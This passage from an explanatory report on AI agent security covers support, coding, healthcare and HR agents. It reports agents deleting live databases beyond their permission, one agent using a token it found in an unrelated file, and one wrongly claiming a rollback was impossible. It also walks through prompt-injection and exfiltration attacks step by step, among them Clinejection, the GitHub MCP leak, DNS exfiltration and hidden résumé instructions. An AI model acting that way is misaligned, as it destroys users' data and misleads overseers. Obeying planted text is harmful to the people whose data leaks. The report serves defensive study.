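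In August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that it would require human confirmation for eight actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password, but not for sending email. After the PipeLeak disclosure, Claw Times reports, Salesforce said that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and made confirmation the default for agents' email actions too. Confirmation only helps if the right person gives it, since a customer who wants a wrongful cancellation will confirm it.

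Capsule found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, where text in a SharePoint form could make an agent email customer data to an attacker. In Capsule's tests, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still sent the data. Microsoft treated this as a flaw in its own product. It released a patch in January 2026 and listed the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Salesforce had not listed PipeLeak there when Capsule published its findings.

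PipeLeak was one of three reported attacks that began with a form and took data out of Agentforce. The first was ForcedLeak, which the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. ForcedLeak sent data to an outside web address, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* quotes Salesforce saying its patches prevent agents' output from going to untrusted addresses. PipeLeak avoided that restriction by using email.

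Zenity disclosed the third attack, SalesBleed, in September 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that it bypassed the control on web addresses by using DNS, the system that translates a site's name into a network address. A computer looks up the name before it contacts the site, and the lookup can reach a server that the name's owner controls, so data written into the name can leave even if no page loads. Zenity used planted text to request company names and deal sizes, but it could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. Salesforce fixed the bypass on 18 August 2026, about two months after Zenity reported it.

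Each fix blocked one way to send data out, but the agent could still read a stranger's text and other customers' records in the same session. Limiting which records the agent can read would be more robust. If an employee asks for a review of one lead, the server could return only that lead, so the planted instructions could expose only what the attacker had typed into the form. However, the agent could no longer compare leads or look for duplicates, which some companies will want it to do.

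## What goes wrong in coding agents?

The person using a coding agent is usually a developer who already has the right to change the code, so direct attacks matter less than in customer support. Most of the danger comes from text other people wrote and from mistakes the agent makes with the developer's access.

A typical coding agent reads and edits files in a working directory, which holds a copy of a repository (a project's code and its history). It can install packages, which are code that others have published for reuse. It also has a shell, which runs any command the developer could type. Unless the developer sets up a separate account, these commands run with the developer's permissions and can use any passwords and keys stored on the machine.

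### Why a shell is hard to restrict

Suppose the shop's tracking page shows the wrong delivery date, and the developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent reads a customer's bug report, looks up the documentation of a date library, installs a newer version of the library and runs the tests. Outsiders wrote the report, the documentation and the package. Configuration files can also carry over planted text from an earlier session, as described above. The agent uses the shell in almost every such task, so an outsider's text is often one call away from a sink that can do nearly anything. A support agent can often manage without an email tool, but a coding agent needs the shell to run tests and check its work.

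A list of permitted tools does little to restrict a coding agent, because the shell counts as one tool. If the harness removes the agent's web tool, a shell command can still make web requests. The harness can instead list forbidden commands, but there are many ways to write a command that does the same thing. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie et al., 2025) describes an agent that blocked one common way of deleting files but could still run other code that deleted them.

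A list of permitted commands is stricter, but many ordinary commands run code that the list doesn't mention. The command that runs a project's tests executes whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have just edited them. Installing a package can run a script that the package's author included, and that script never appears in the model's context.

### The GitHub MCP case

An agent can leak private code even without a shell if it can read and write repositories on GitHub. The official GitHub MCP server, one of Willison's examples of the lethal trifecta, lets an agent act with the user's GitHub account. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an outsider could use this to read private repositories:

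1. The attacker files an issue in the user's public repository. The text looks like a friendly suggestion. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes its complaint that the project's author "is not widely recognized", which it proposes to fix with material from the author's other repositories.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent reads the planted issue and opens the user's private repositories.
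4. The agent puts what it found into a pull request in the public repository, where anyone can read it.

The security company tested this in Claude Desktop with Claude 4 Opus, using demonstration repositories. The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's salary, and their plan to move to South America. The user had read and write access to all of these repositories, so GitHub's permission checks allowed every call.

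By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. But Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching its server, because the tools worked as intended. It advises users to give an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and suggests a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have blocked step 3. It would also hinder a developer who needs to change two repositories for one feature, and it wouldn't stop planted text from damaging the one repository the agent can use. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but a developer can get much of the benefit from an access token limited to one repository.

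In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, and block them by default. It acknowledged that this doesn't stop leaks of other data. A scanner can recognise the format of an access token, but the salary and the moving plans were written in ordinary sentences, so they would probably have passed.

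### From an issue title to a software release

An attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installations, reached real users. In December 2025 Cline's maintainers set up another agent, Claude Code, to sort new issues on GitHub. Anyone could start this agent by opening an issue, and it had a shell. Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how an attacker could get from there to Cline's published software:

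1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a package. The harness copies the title straight into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent installs the package, and a script inside it runs automatically.
3. The script replaces files in a build cache, a store of downloaded packages that saves time in later jobs.
4. That night, the job that publishes Cline's test releases loads the altered files. They run with access to the publishing credentials and send them to the attacker.
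5. The attacker publishes a new version of Cline. The credentials for test releases also work for the main product.

Willison (2026) notes that the issue-sorting job had no access to the publishing credentials, which should have limited the damage. But that job and the publishing job stored their packages in the cache under the same name, so packages could pass from one to the other. A review of only the agent's tools and permissions would have missed this path. When Khan tried the first two steps on a copy of the repository, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, installed the package every time.

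Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February, after trying several times to reach the company. Cline removed the issue-sorting agent the same day, stopped its release jobs from using the cache and replaced its credentials. However, it revoked the wrong token for npm, the site that distributes Cline's command-line version. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish an altered version that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent.

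Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that the altered version was available for about eight hours and delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project. Users still got a program they didn't ask for, and the attacker could have chosen a far more harmful one. Khan couldn't confirm that the attacker got in through the issue-sorting agent, although he thought it was the most obvious route. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test code before he published his report, and then used this route.

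Cline's fix was drastic because it gave up automatic issue sorting. Khan suggested a narrower fix that would let the agent read files and make the few GitHub calls it needs, but not run commands or write files. Sorting issues seems to require little more than that access.

### How often do coding agents run an attacker's command?

*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo et al., 2025) tests six popular coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. It assumes that the developer has connected a malicious tool through MCP, and measures how often that tool can make the agent run a command. A revised version adds newer agent releases and models from 2026.

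In each test, the developer asks for a simple maze game. The malicious tool's description claims that the agent must call it first to set up the session. When the agent does, the tool's result claims that the agent must run a shell command to finish the setup. The team had already extracted each agent's system prompt, which helped them tailor the text to that agent. They made ten attempts with each agent-model pair and counted an attempt as successful if the agent called the shell with the intended command.

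With older releases and older models, the attack succeeded in 182 of 250 attempts (73%), including at least two of the ten attempts on each of the 25 pairs. When the researchers put all the instructions into the description, 26 attempts succeeded (10%). They suggest that models treat a description as documentation but a result as guidance on what to do next. A result also comes at the end of the context, where it may have more influence.

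With the latest releases and newer models, the attack succeeded in 46 of 180 attempts (26%). Xie and colleagues give two reasons for the drop:

- Cursor and Claude Code now use progressive disclosure. At first, the harness shows the model only the names of external tools, and it supplies a full description when the model needs one. A model that is writing a maze game has little reason to look up an unfamiliar set-up tool, so it never reads the false claim in the description.
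- Newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, more often refuse to follow a procedure that arrives in a tool's result.

The researchers also ran the new releases with the old models, which helps separate the effect of the new releases from that of the new models. The next table shows successful attacks on the four agents they could compare this way with Claude models.

| Agent | Old release, Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | New release, Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | New release, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |
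|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Code | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Cline | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Windsurf | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The new releases of Cursor and Claude Code blocked most attacks even with the old models, while those of Cline and Windsurf made almost no difference. Progressive disclosure plausibly explains this, although the releases probably changed in other ways too. The newer Claude models resisted every attack, including on Cline and Windsurf.

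Other models did much worse. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, all ten attempts succeeded on each of Cline, Windsurf and Trae, and three of ten succeeded on Cursor. With Grok 4.20, all ten succeeded on Cline. GPT-5.5 ran the command at most twice in ten attempts on any agent. The team couldn't test a new release of Copilot because GitHub had stopped accepting new individual subscribers.

Xie and colleagues report mixed evidence for their claims that separating tool descriptions from the prompt is the decisive defence and that agents without it remain exposed whichever model they use. Cline and Windsurf resisted every attack with the newer Claude models, while Cursor sometimes failed to resist with Gemini even though it hides the descriptions. For Cline users, the choice of model seems to matter more than whether they run an old or new release.

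The zeros are also uncertain, because ten failed attempts on one pair are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The attack relied on a description that the model reads at the start, so an attacker who knew about progressive disclosure would try something else. Hiding descriptions also can't help much against a malicious tool that seems useful for the task, like the companion tools in *Les Dissonances*, because the model will load its description.

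In one of the older tests, Claude Code sent the attacker's command to a second model, which correctly flagged it as an injection. But the harness only passed this verdict to the main model as advice, and the main model treated it as a false alarm and ran the command. The command would not have run if the harness itself had enforced the verdict.

### Deletions without an attacker

Coding agents have also destroyed data when nobody was attacking them. In July 2025, SaaStr, which runs a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and hosts programs. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes.

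Replit used one database for both development and live data, so the access its coding agent needed for testing also let it delete real records. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its queries returned nothing. It then incorrectly told SaaStr that a rollback was impossible, but SaaStr recovered its data.

Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr believed separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but saw no way to truly enforce a code freeze.

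Separate databases are not enough if one credential opens both. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, had a separate staging environment, meaning a copy of its system for testing. In April 2026 its agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working there when it ran into a problem with a credential. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account of what followed:

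1. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway.
2. It searched for a credential that would let it do so, and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
3. It used the token to delete the volume. The volume contained the live database, and the backups that Crane could see disappeared with it.

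The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild the rest from payments, calendars and emails.

When Crane later asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused the action. But the project's rules did ban destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, and the ban didn't prevent the deletion.

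Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the token gave access to the whole account. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token, but Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed and the process didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point. Railway's tokens could be limited to one project or environment, and a token for staging alone would have prevented the deletion. But Abdelwahab doesn't mention any ordinary token limited to one kind of action, such as managing domains. If Crane needed to manage the live system's domains, even the narrowest of these tokens might have let the agent delete that system's data.

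Railway also gave a person who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to undo it, but deleted the volume at once when a program sent the same request. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to programs. It recovered the lost data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

In a third case, the destructive command looked harmless. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database of a personal website. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database management tool, that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command takes the address of a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that Prisma uses for its calculations, but the agent gave it the address of the live database.

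Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The reset affected all 22 tables, and the developer could restore only part of the data from backups. A check for commands containing words like "delete" or "drop" would have missed this command, because the harm depended on a single argument.

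| Case | Access that the agent used | Missing separation | How the owner got data back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Its normal development access | Test and live data shared one database | Rollback |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token from an unrelated file | The token worked in staging and in the live system | Railway recovered it |
| Supabase website, July 2026 | A direct connection to the live database | The agent could use the live database as a disposable one | Backups and other sources, in part |

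Coding agents can also delete files by mistake. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. A program that deletes a folder without recognising such a link can also delete the files the link leads to.

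Madden, who leads engineering at Prisma, blames the tools, not the agents, for such losses. He says warnings don't help much because the error message often includes the option that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task will use it. Prisma's new version has no command for emptying a database and doesn't need a shadow database. It also won't change a database that isn't in the expected state.

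This design would have prevented the accident with the shadow database, but not the one at PocketOS, where the agent went straight to the hosting provider. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the live database's credentials from connecting directly and running whatever it likes. He therefore wants to keep those credentials away from the agent, and Prisma plans a service that would make approved changes on the agent's behalf. (Sandboxes and approval prompts can limit the damage too, at a cost discussed later.)

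## What goes wrong in healthcare agents?

A healthcare agent can write a wrong dose into a patient's record without causing any visible failure, and clinicians may rely on that dose for weeks. By contrast, developers usually notice quickly when a coding agent deletes a database.

A record agent reads and writes electronic health records for hospital or clinic staff, usually through FHIR, the common standard for exchanging these records. The agent in *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test environment, is typical. It can look up diagnoses, laboratory results, medication orders and clinical notes. It can also order drugs and tests, refer the patient to a specialist, book appointments and send messages.

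A patient-facing agent talks to patients, for example to judge how urgent their symptoms are (triage), book a visit or renew a prescription. In a Utah pilot, an agent from Doctronic can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors review its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

One agent can also both talk to patients and work with their records. The agent tested in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) has 18 tools, including tools for reading the record, writing to it and interviewing a simulated patient. The patient's words are then in the same context as the tools that change the record.

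### From a referral letter to an order

Many people outside a hospital contribute text to its records. Patients send messages and fill in forms, other clinics send letters, and laboratories and devices send results with comments attached. An agent that summarises a record reads all of this along with the doctors' own notes.

This text can cause harm without containing any instructions. Suppose a patient takes 15 mg of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week. Taking that dose every day can be fatal. Another clinic refers the patient to a hospital, and its letter mistakenly says "15 mg daily".

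| Step | What happens | Where a clinician could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The letter arrives, and the record system files it as an outside document | Someone reads the letter and knows that patients take this drug weekly |
| 2 | The agent reads the letter and changes the medication list to "15 mg daily" | Whoever approves the change compares it with the old entry or the pharmacy's records |
| 3 | Three weeks later the patient needs a renewal, and the agent drafts an order from the list | The doctor who signs the order compares it with the previous one |
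| 4 | The order reaches the pharmacy | The pharmacist questions the dose |

The mistake reaches the order through the medication list. At step 3 the agent doesn't need to open the letter, and a doctor who checks the order against the list will find that they match. Step 2 is a better place to catch the mistake, because the old and new doses are both visible. Recording the outside letter as the source of the new entry would help. The ordering system could also reject daily methotrexate for arthritis, even when it matches the list.

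An attacker who altered the letter could cause the same order, and a scanner for planted instructions would miss the change, as it would miss a poisoned memory. Altering data can matter as much as disclosing it, because a false dose can injure the patient. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) also uses changed medication doses to show why write access can be more dangerous than read access. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, adds that an altered medical report looks like a normal one, so it may influence care before anyone notices.

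### Errors that look like ordinary work

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), from the Charité hospital in Berlin, measured how often agents make such errors without an attacker. Six agents, including ones running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, worked on 48 invented radiology cases. They had to record who had been told about a finding, prepare notes for a cancer meeting, or update a follow-up recommendation. Forty-three of the cases also had a version in which one outside document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body, was misleading but contained no instructions.

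Three radiologists decided in advance which errors could have immediate consequences for a patient. With only ordinary permission checks, the agents made at least one such error in 19.4% of runs on average, ranging from 7.3% to 27.1% depending on the agent. These figures include the versions without a misleading document, so they don't measure the effect of the misleading document alone.

In the misleading versions, the agents opened the altered document in 83% of runs, whether or not they went on to make an error. They cited that document as a source for 58% of their false statements. The agents had usually read the relevant information and misjudged it, so telling them to read more of the record would probably not have helped much.

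The team then added checks that ran before each write. Eleven fixed rules tested, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current. In one case, a scan showed a blood clot in the lungs that nobody had yet reported to the treating doctors. The agent's summary of that scan also listed a finding from an earlier X-ray as already communicated, which could have suggested that the doctors knew about the scan. A rule blocked the summary because the cited report belonged to a different examination.

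Overall, the rules lowered the share of runs with a serious error from 19.4% to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a second language model as a checker lowered it to 13.2%. About two thirds of the blocked writes would have been harmless, but the agents could revise them, and their task success did not fall detectably.

A reviewer who reads only an agent's final answer is unlikely to catch a wrong order. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took correct runs from *MedAgentBench* (2025), a widely used test of agents that work with medical records, and made 416 copies with one planted error each. The errors included a tenfold dose, a wrong patient, a wrong drug code and a skipped laboratory test. For five of the eight error types, the final answer was the same as in the correct run.

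Six language models then reviewed the runs. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and no higher a share of the faulty ones. When they also saw the tool calls and the record system's responses, they flagged only 7% of correct runs and caught most of the errors. Even with the full run, MedGemma 27B, the only reviewer with special medical training, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models caught all nine.

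High test scores can hide the same problem. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that the best models complete about 94% of MedAgentBench's tasks. But the test's grader accepted all 38 of Ghafouri's runs in which the agent placed an order without first checking the laboratory result. The order happened to be right, but it could have been wrong for another patient.

### Planted text in medical agents

Kearns attacked a working application that writes medical reports from a doctor's visit notes, including reports on whether a patient has Covid-19. The original version gave one agent every tool. Kearns then split the work among several agents, each with only the data and tools it needed. The tests used 500 attacks and five smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

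| Where the attacker planted text | Success against the original | Success against the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Text fields in the visit record | 42% | 25% |
| A library of reference X-rays | 31% | 10% |

The redesign stopped most attacks that aimed at something other than the report. The success rate of attempts to disclose data or misuse tools, for example, fell from 21.7% to 2.5%, and no attack on the new version disclosed a patient's record. But 32 of the 35 attacks that still succeeded changed the Covid-19 diagnosis. An agent needs to write diagnoses to do its job, so removing tools and data it doesn't need can't prevent it from writing a false one. Kearns concludes that something other than a language model has to verify the clinical result.

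Studies of chatbots that only give advice report higher figures. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, planted text led three commercial models to give unsafe advice in 102 of 108 simulated conversations (94%), including recommendations of drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy. *MPIB* (2026) also scores models' answers, testing 13 models on 9,697 cases. None of these chatbots could open a record or place an order, so a patient or doctor would have to follow the advice before it did any harm. The 94% can't be compared with Kearns's 42%, because the attacks and definitions of success differ.

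Patients can also attack an agent directly, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found direct attacks generally more effective than indirect ones on its medical tasks. In January 2026 the security company Mindgard manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the chatbot tripled the usual dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* reports that the false dose appeared in a note prepared for a physician, and that the system reloaded the note in the same user's later conversations.

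Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told MedCity News (2026) that unsafe text "doesn't authorize a prescription". The Utah pilot doesn't allow the agent to issue new prescriptions, renew controlled drugs or change a treatment plan. If ordinary code enforces these limits, they hold no matter what the chatbot writes, and Pavelle's reply is convincing about OxyContin prescriptions in Utah. It is less reassuring about the note, because a doctor who trusts it could miss the false dose. Mindgard tested the public chatbot and requested no prescriptions, so its work doesn't show that the pilot would have issued one.

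### Reading more than the task needs

An agent can also intrude on a patient's privacy without revealing anything. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested five models with one tool that returned identifiers, such as names, addresses and social security numbers, and two that returned clinical data without identifiers. Some tasks, such as grading a patient's kidney disease, needed only the clinical data. The patients were synthetic, and their identifiers were unique markers that the researchers could search for in the answers. The experiment had 374,000 trials.

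The table covers the tasks that needed no identifiers. Its figures are averages over three system prompts, which ranged from no privacy rule to a strict one.

| Model | Fetched identifiers | Fetched them, but none appeared in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

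Most of the requests pressured the model, so these rates overstate what would happen in everyday use. When the user asked only for the clinical task, the first three models fetched identifiers in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials. When the user claimed that someone had already approved all tool calls, they fetched identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials. A harness could check whether such an approval exists, but the model had no evidence beyond the user's claim.

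Fetching the identifiers did not clearly improve the answers. But when the prompt contained a moderate privacy rule, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to fetch identifiers in 15.4% of the tasks that needed them. Lee and colleagues suggest not offering the identifier tool for purely clinical work. That is easy in their set-up, but real clinical notes often contain names, so a tool that returns notes will return identifiers too.

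### The "minimum necessary" rule

The privacy rule of HIPAA, the main US federal law on health data, requires hospitals, insurers and similar organisations to take reasonable steps to limit the health information they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The rule, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, also binds "business associates", which would normally include a company that runs an agent on a hospital's patient data.

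Treatment is partly exempt from HIPAA's minimum necessary rule. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department, says the rule doesn't apply when one provider discloses information to another for treatment, or requests it for that purpose. The rule does apply when a hospital uses its own records for treatment, according to HHS's *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery*. However, the hospital can set access by role and let everyone who treats patients open entire records, if its policy explicitly says so and gives a justification. Nobody has to review each use.

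The guidance dates from 2002 and 2003, so applying it to agents takes some interpretation. A hospital can probably let an agent load a whole record to help a doctor treat that patient, if its policy covers this. Much current use seems to be of this kind. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), 92.5% of the prompts that staff sent to a hospital's record-search assistant concerned direct patient care. Loading the whole record would be harder to justify for an agent that books appointments or handles bills, because it rarely needs more than contact details, insurance and the reason for the visit.

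The law does not require every tool call to be necessary, but Lee and colleagues describe this as a stricter rule that a hospital could impose on its agents. A hospital has a security reason to do so even where the law permits more, because a whole record contains more private data for an attacker to steal and more text by outsiders that could mislead the agent. Database permissions can keep the agent out of other patients' records, but they don't reduce what it reads about the right patient unless someone also limits which fields it can read.

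### A privacy tool in the wrong setting

Removing identifiers before passing data on is another way to protect patients, but it depends on the tool that removes them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that write their own tools and save them for later tasks. In one case, an agent working with customer data wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later reused the tool on medical data, it removed the listed details but left each patient's age and postal code.

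Someone who knows a neighbour's age and postal code might be able to identify that neighbour's record and read the diagnosis. Testing the tool on customer data would not have revealed a fault. The danger came from using it on records whose remaining details were more sensitive, and from treating its output as anonymous. This is a form of permission laundering, like the salary summary example from Jiang and colleagues.

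The researchers wrote this case and four others by hand, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens. They also report that, in a separate set of 25 tests for software flaws such as unsafe handling of file paths, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of trials on average. They suggest having a second model check a saved tool whenever an agent reuses it in a new setting, but they didn't test this.

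### Known incidents

Documented incidents involving healthcare agents are scarce. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes one from Ontario in 2024. An Otter meeting assistant joined a video call between hospital doctors through a recurring calendar invitation, transcribed their discussion of seven patients, and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. No attacker was involved. The assistant passed data from a private source, the meeting, to a sink, the email, whose recipients came from an outdated guest list.

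Other recent cases are only loosely related. Bettelheim also reports that in 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia got into non-public parts of a government network, but the agent was not part of anyone's care. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients after a worker, rather than an agent, uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). None of the three incidents involved text planted in a patient's record.

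Such agents are still new, which may partly explain the scarcity. In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for the security company Imprivata, 28% of organisations regularly used agents, and another 44% were testing them. Some incidents may also go unrecorded, since 72% of respondents said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal IT approval.

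## What goes wrong in HR agents?

Companies use agents for two HR jobs with different risks. A recruitment agent reads documents from applicants, who have an incentive to influence it. An employee-service agent answers questions from staff and can access records of pay, leave and disciplinary cases, so the main danger is that it shows one employee's records to another.

### Hidden text in real résumés

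A recruitment agent typically compares each résumé with the job requirements and returns a score, a ranking or a shortlist. The résumé is an untrusted source, and the sink is the call that advances or rejects the applicant. Applicants can hide text in a résumé by making it white or tiny. A recruiter who opens the file sees nothing unusual, but the text-extraction software passes the hidden text to the model with the rest.

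*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting-software company hireEZ. The detector used fixed rules to find text that a person couldn't see, for example because its colour nearly matched the background. A language model then judged whether each passage was a deliberate manipulation or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 of the résumés, about 1%.

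More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instructions. Most of these résumés instead had hidden professional content, such as extra lists of skills. This can mislead screening software, but it isn't prompt injection in the strict sense, because the model still does the task the recruiter gave it. Based on the shares Zhang and colleagues report, only about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained instructions.

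Hidden keywords are also older than screening by language models. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés until 2023, and many of those applicants were probably trying to fool keyword searches. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

The 1% figure could be too high or too low. Manual checks suggested that about 14% of the detector's alarms were false. Zhang and colleagues still call their estimate a lower bound, because the detector may have missed some hidden text. They inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had not flagged and found no hidden text, but with a sample that small, up to about 3% of such résumés could still contain it, far more than the detector found.

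General-purpose prompt injection detectors did badly on a test set of these résumés. Two caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated ones, because they look for instructions, and a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills. A third caught 87% but also flagged nearly every honest résumé.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get hired. Their data included no hiring decisions, and they chose not to attack live systems.

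### Does planted text move an applicant up the list?

In controlled experiments, adding a single sentence to a résumé often moved the applicant up the ranking. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. The sentence they added to one résumé either praised the candidate or ordered the model to rank the candidate above all others. Neither version mentioned a new qualification.

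In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In the other, five candidates had five years and five had ten. The table shows the average number of places gained over 100 rounds.

| Model | Added sentence | Gain among equal candidates | Gain for a less experienced candidate in the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Order | 4.1 | 6.5 |
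| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Order | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Baxi and colleagues say that less experienced candidates could "occasionally" overtake more experienced ones. That seems to understate the effect of the order on DeepSeek-V3.2. If the model normally put the five less experienced candidates in the bottom half, their average position was eighth, and a gain of 6.5 places took them close to the top.

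When the team added the sentence to several résumés at once, the advantage shrank because the candidates were competing for the same top places. Among equal candidates ranked by DeepSeek-V3.2, the sentence almost never helped once about 80% of the résumés contained it. If only about 1% of real résumés contain hidden text, an applicant who tries this today may be the only one in the pool with this advantage. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the experiment covered one job, small pools and two models that are no longer current.

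In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four newer models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS 120B. They planted instructions at the top, middle or end of a résumé. These included demands for a place on the shortlist, claims that a manager had approved an exception, and directions to accept loosely related experience.

The strongest defences warned the model that résumé text is only evidence and also marked that text. Datamarking, for example, replaces the spaces in the résumé with a special character so that the model can tell which words came from the applicant. Roy and colleagues report that such measures cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but these figures can't describe all four models, because only three complied frequently without protection. A warning alone stopped every observed attack on GPT-OSS 120B, while Nemotron-3-Ultra continued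 to comply even with datamarking.

Attacks that changed the model's decision also corrupted its explanation. Roy and colleagues checked 93 reversed decisions, including some caused by users inside the company, and found a new problem in the model's justification every time. In one example, the model changed a missing qualification from "not met" to "met" and gave reasons. A recruiter who reviews only the explanation could therefore approve the wrong applicant, and would need to check the résumé to catch the error.

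Employees can also misuse a recruitment agent. In this audit, a recruiter could ask for an assessment, but only an authorised administrator could waive a job requirement. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models obeyed about 65% of unauthorised requests to drop a requirement and shortlist the candidate. Adding permission rules, with an identifier supplied by the application, reduced this to 6%, and datamarking the user's text reduced it to about 1%. With both measures, three of the four models still obeyed every authorised request, so they weren't refusing all exceptions.

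Roy and colleagues say that the application must still enforce permissions for consequential actions. Waivers are an easy case because ordinary code can check the user's role before recording one.

### What an applicant can manipulate under each design

A warning or a marker still relies on the model to ignore what the applicant wrote. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports that marking off résumé text as data stopped every attack on a set of 104 synthetic documents. But the screener was a simulation that followed instructions only if they appeared outside the marked text, so the result is weak evidence about real models. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, similar labels made no difference on their own.

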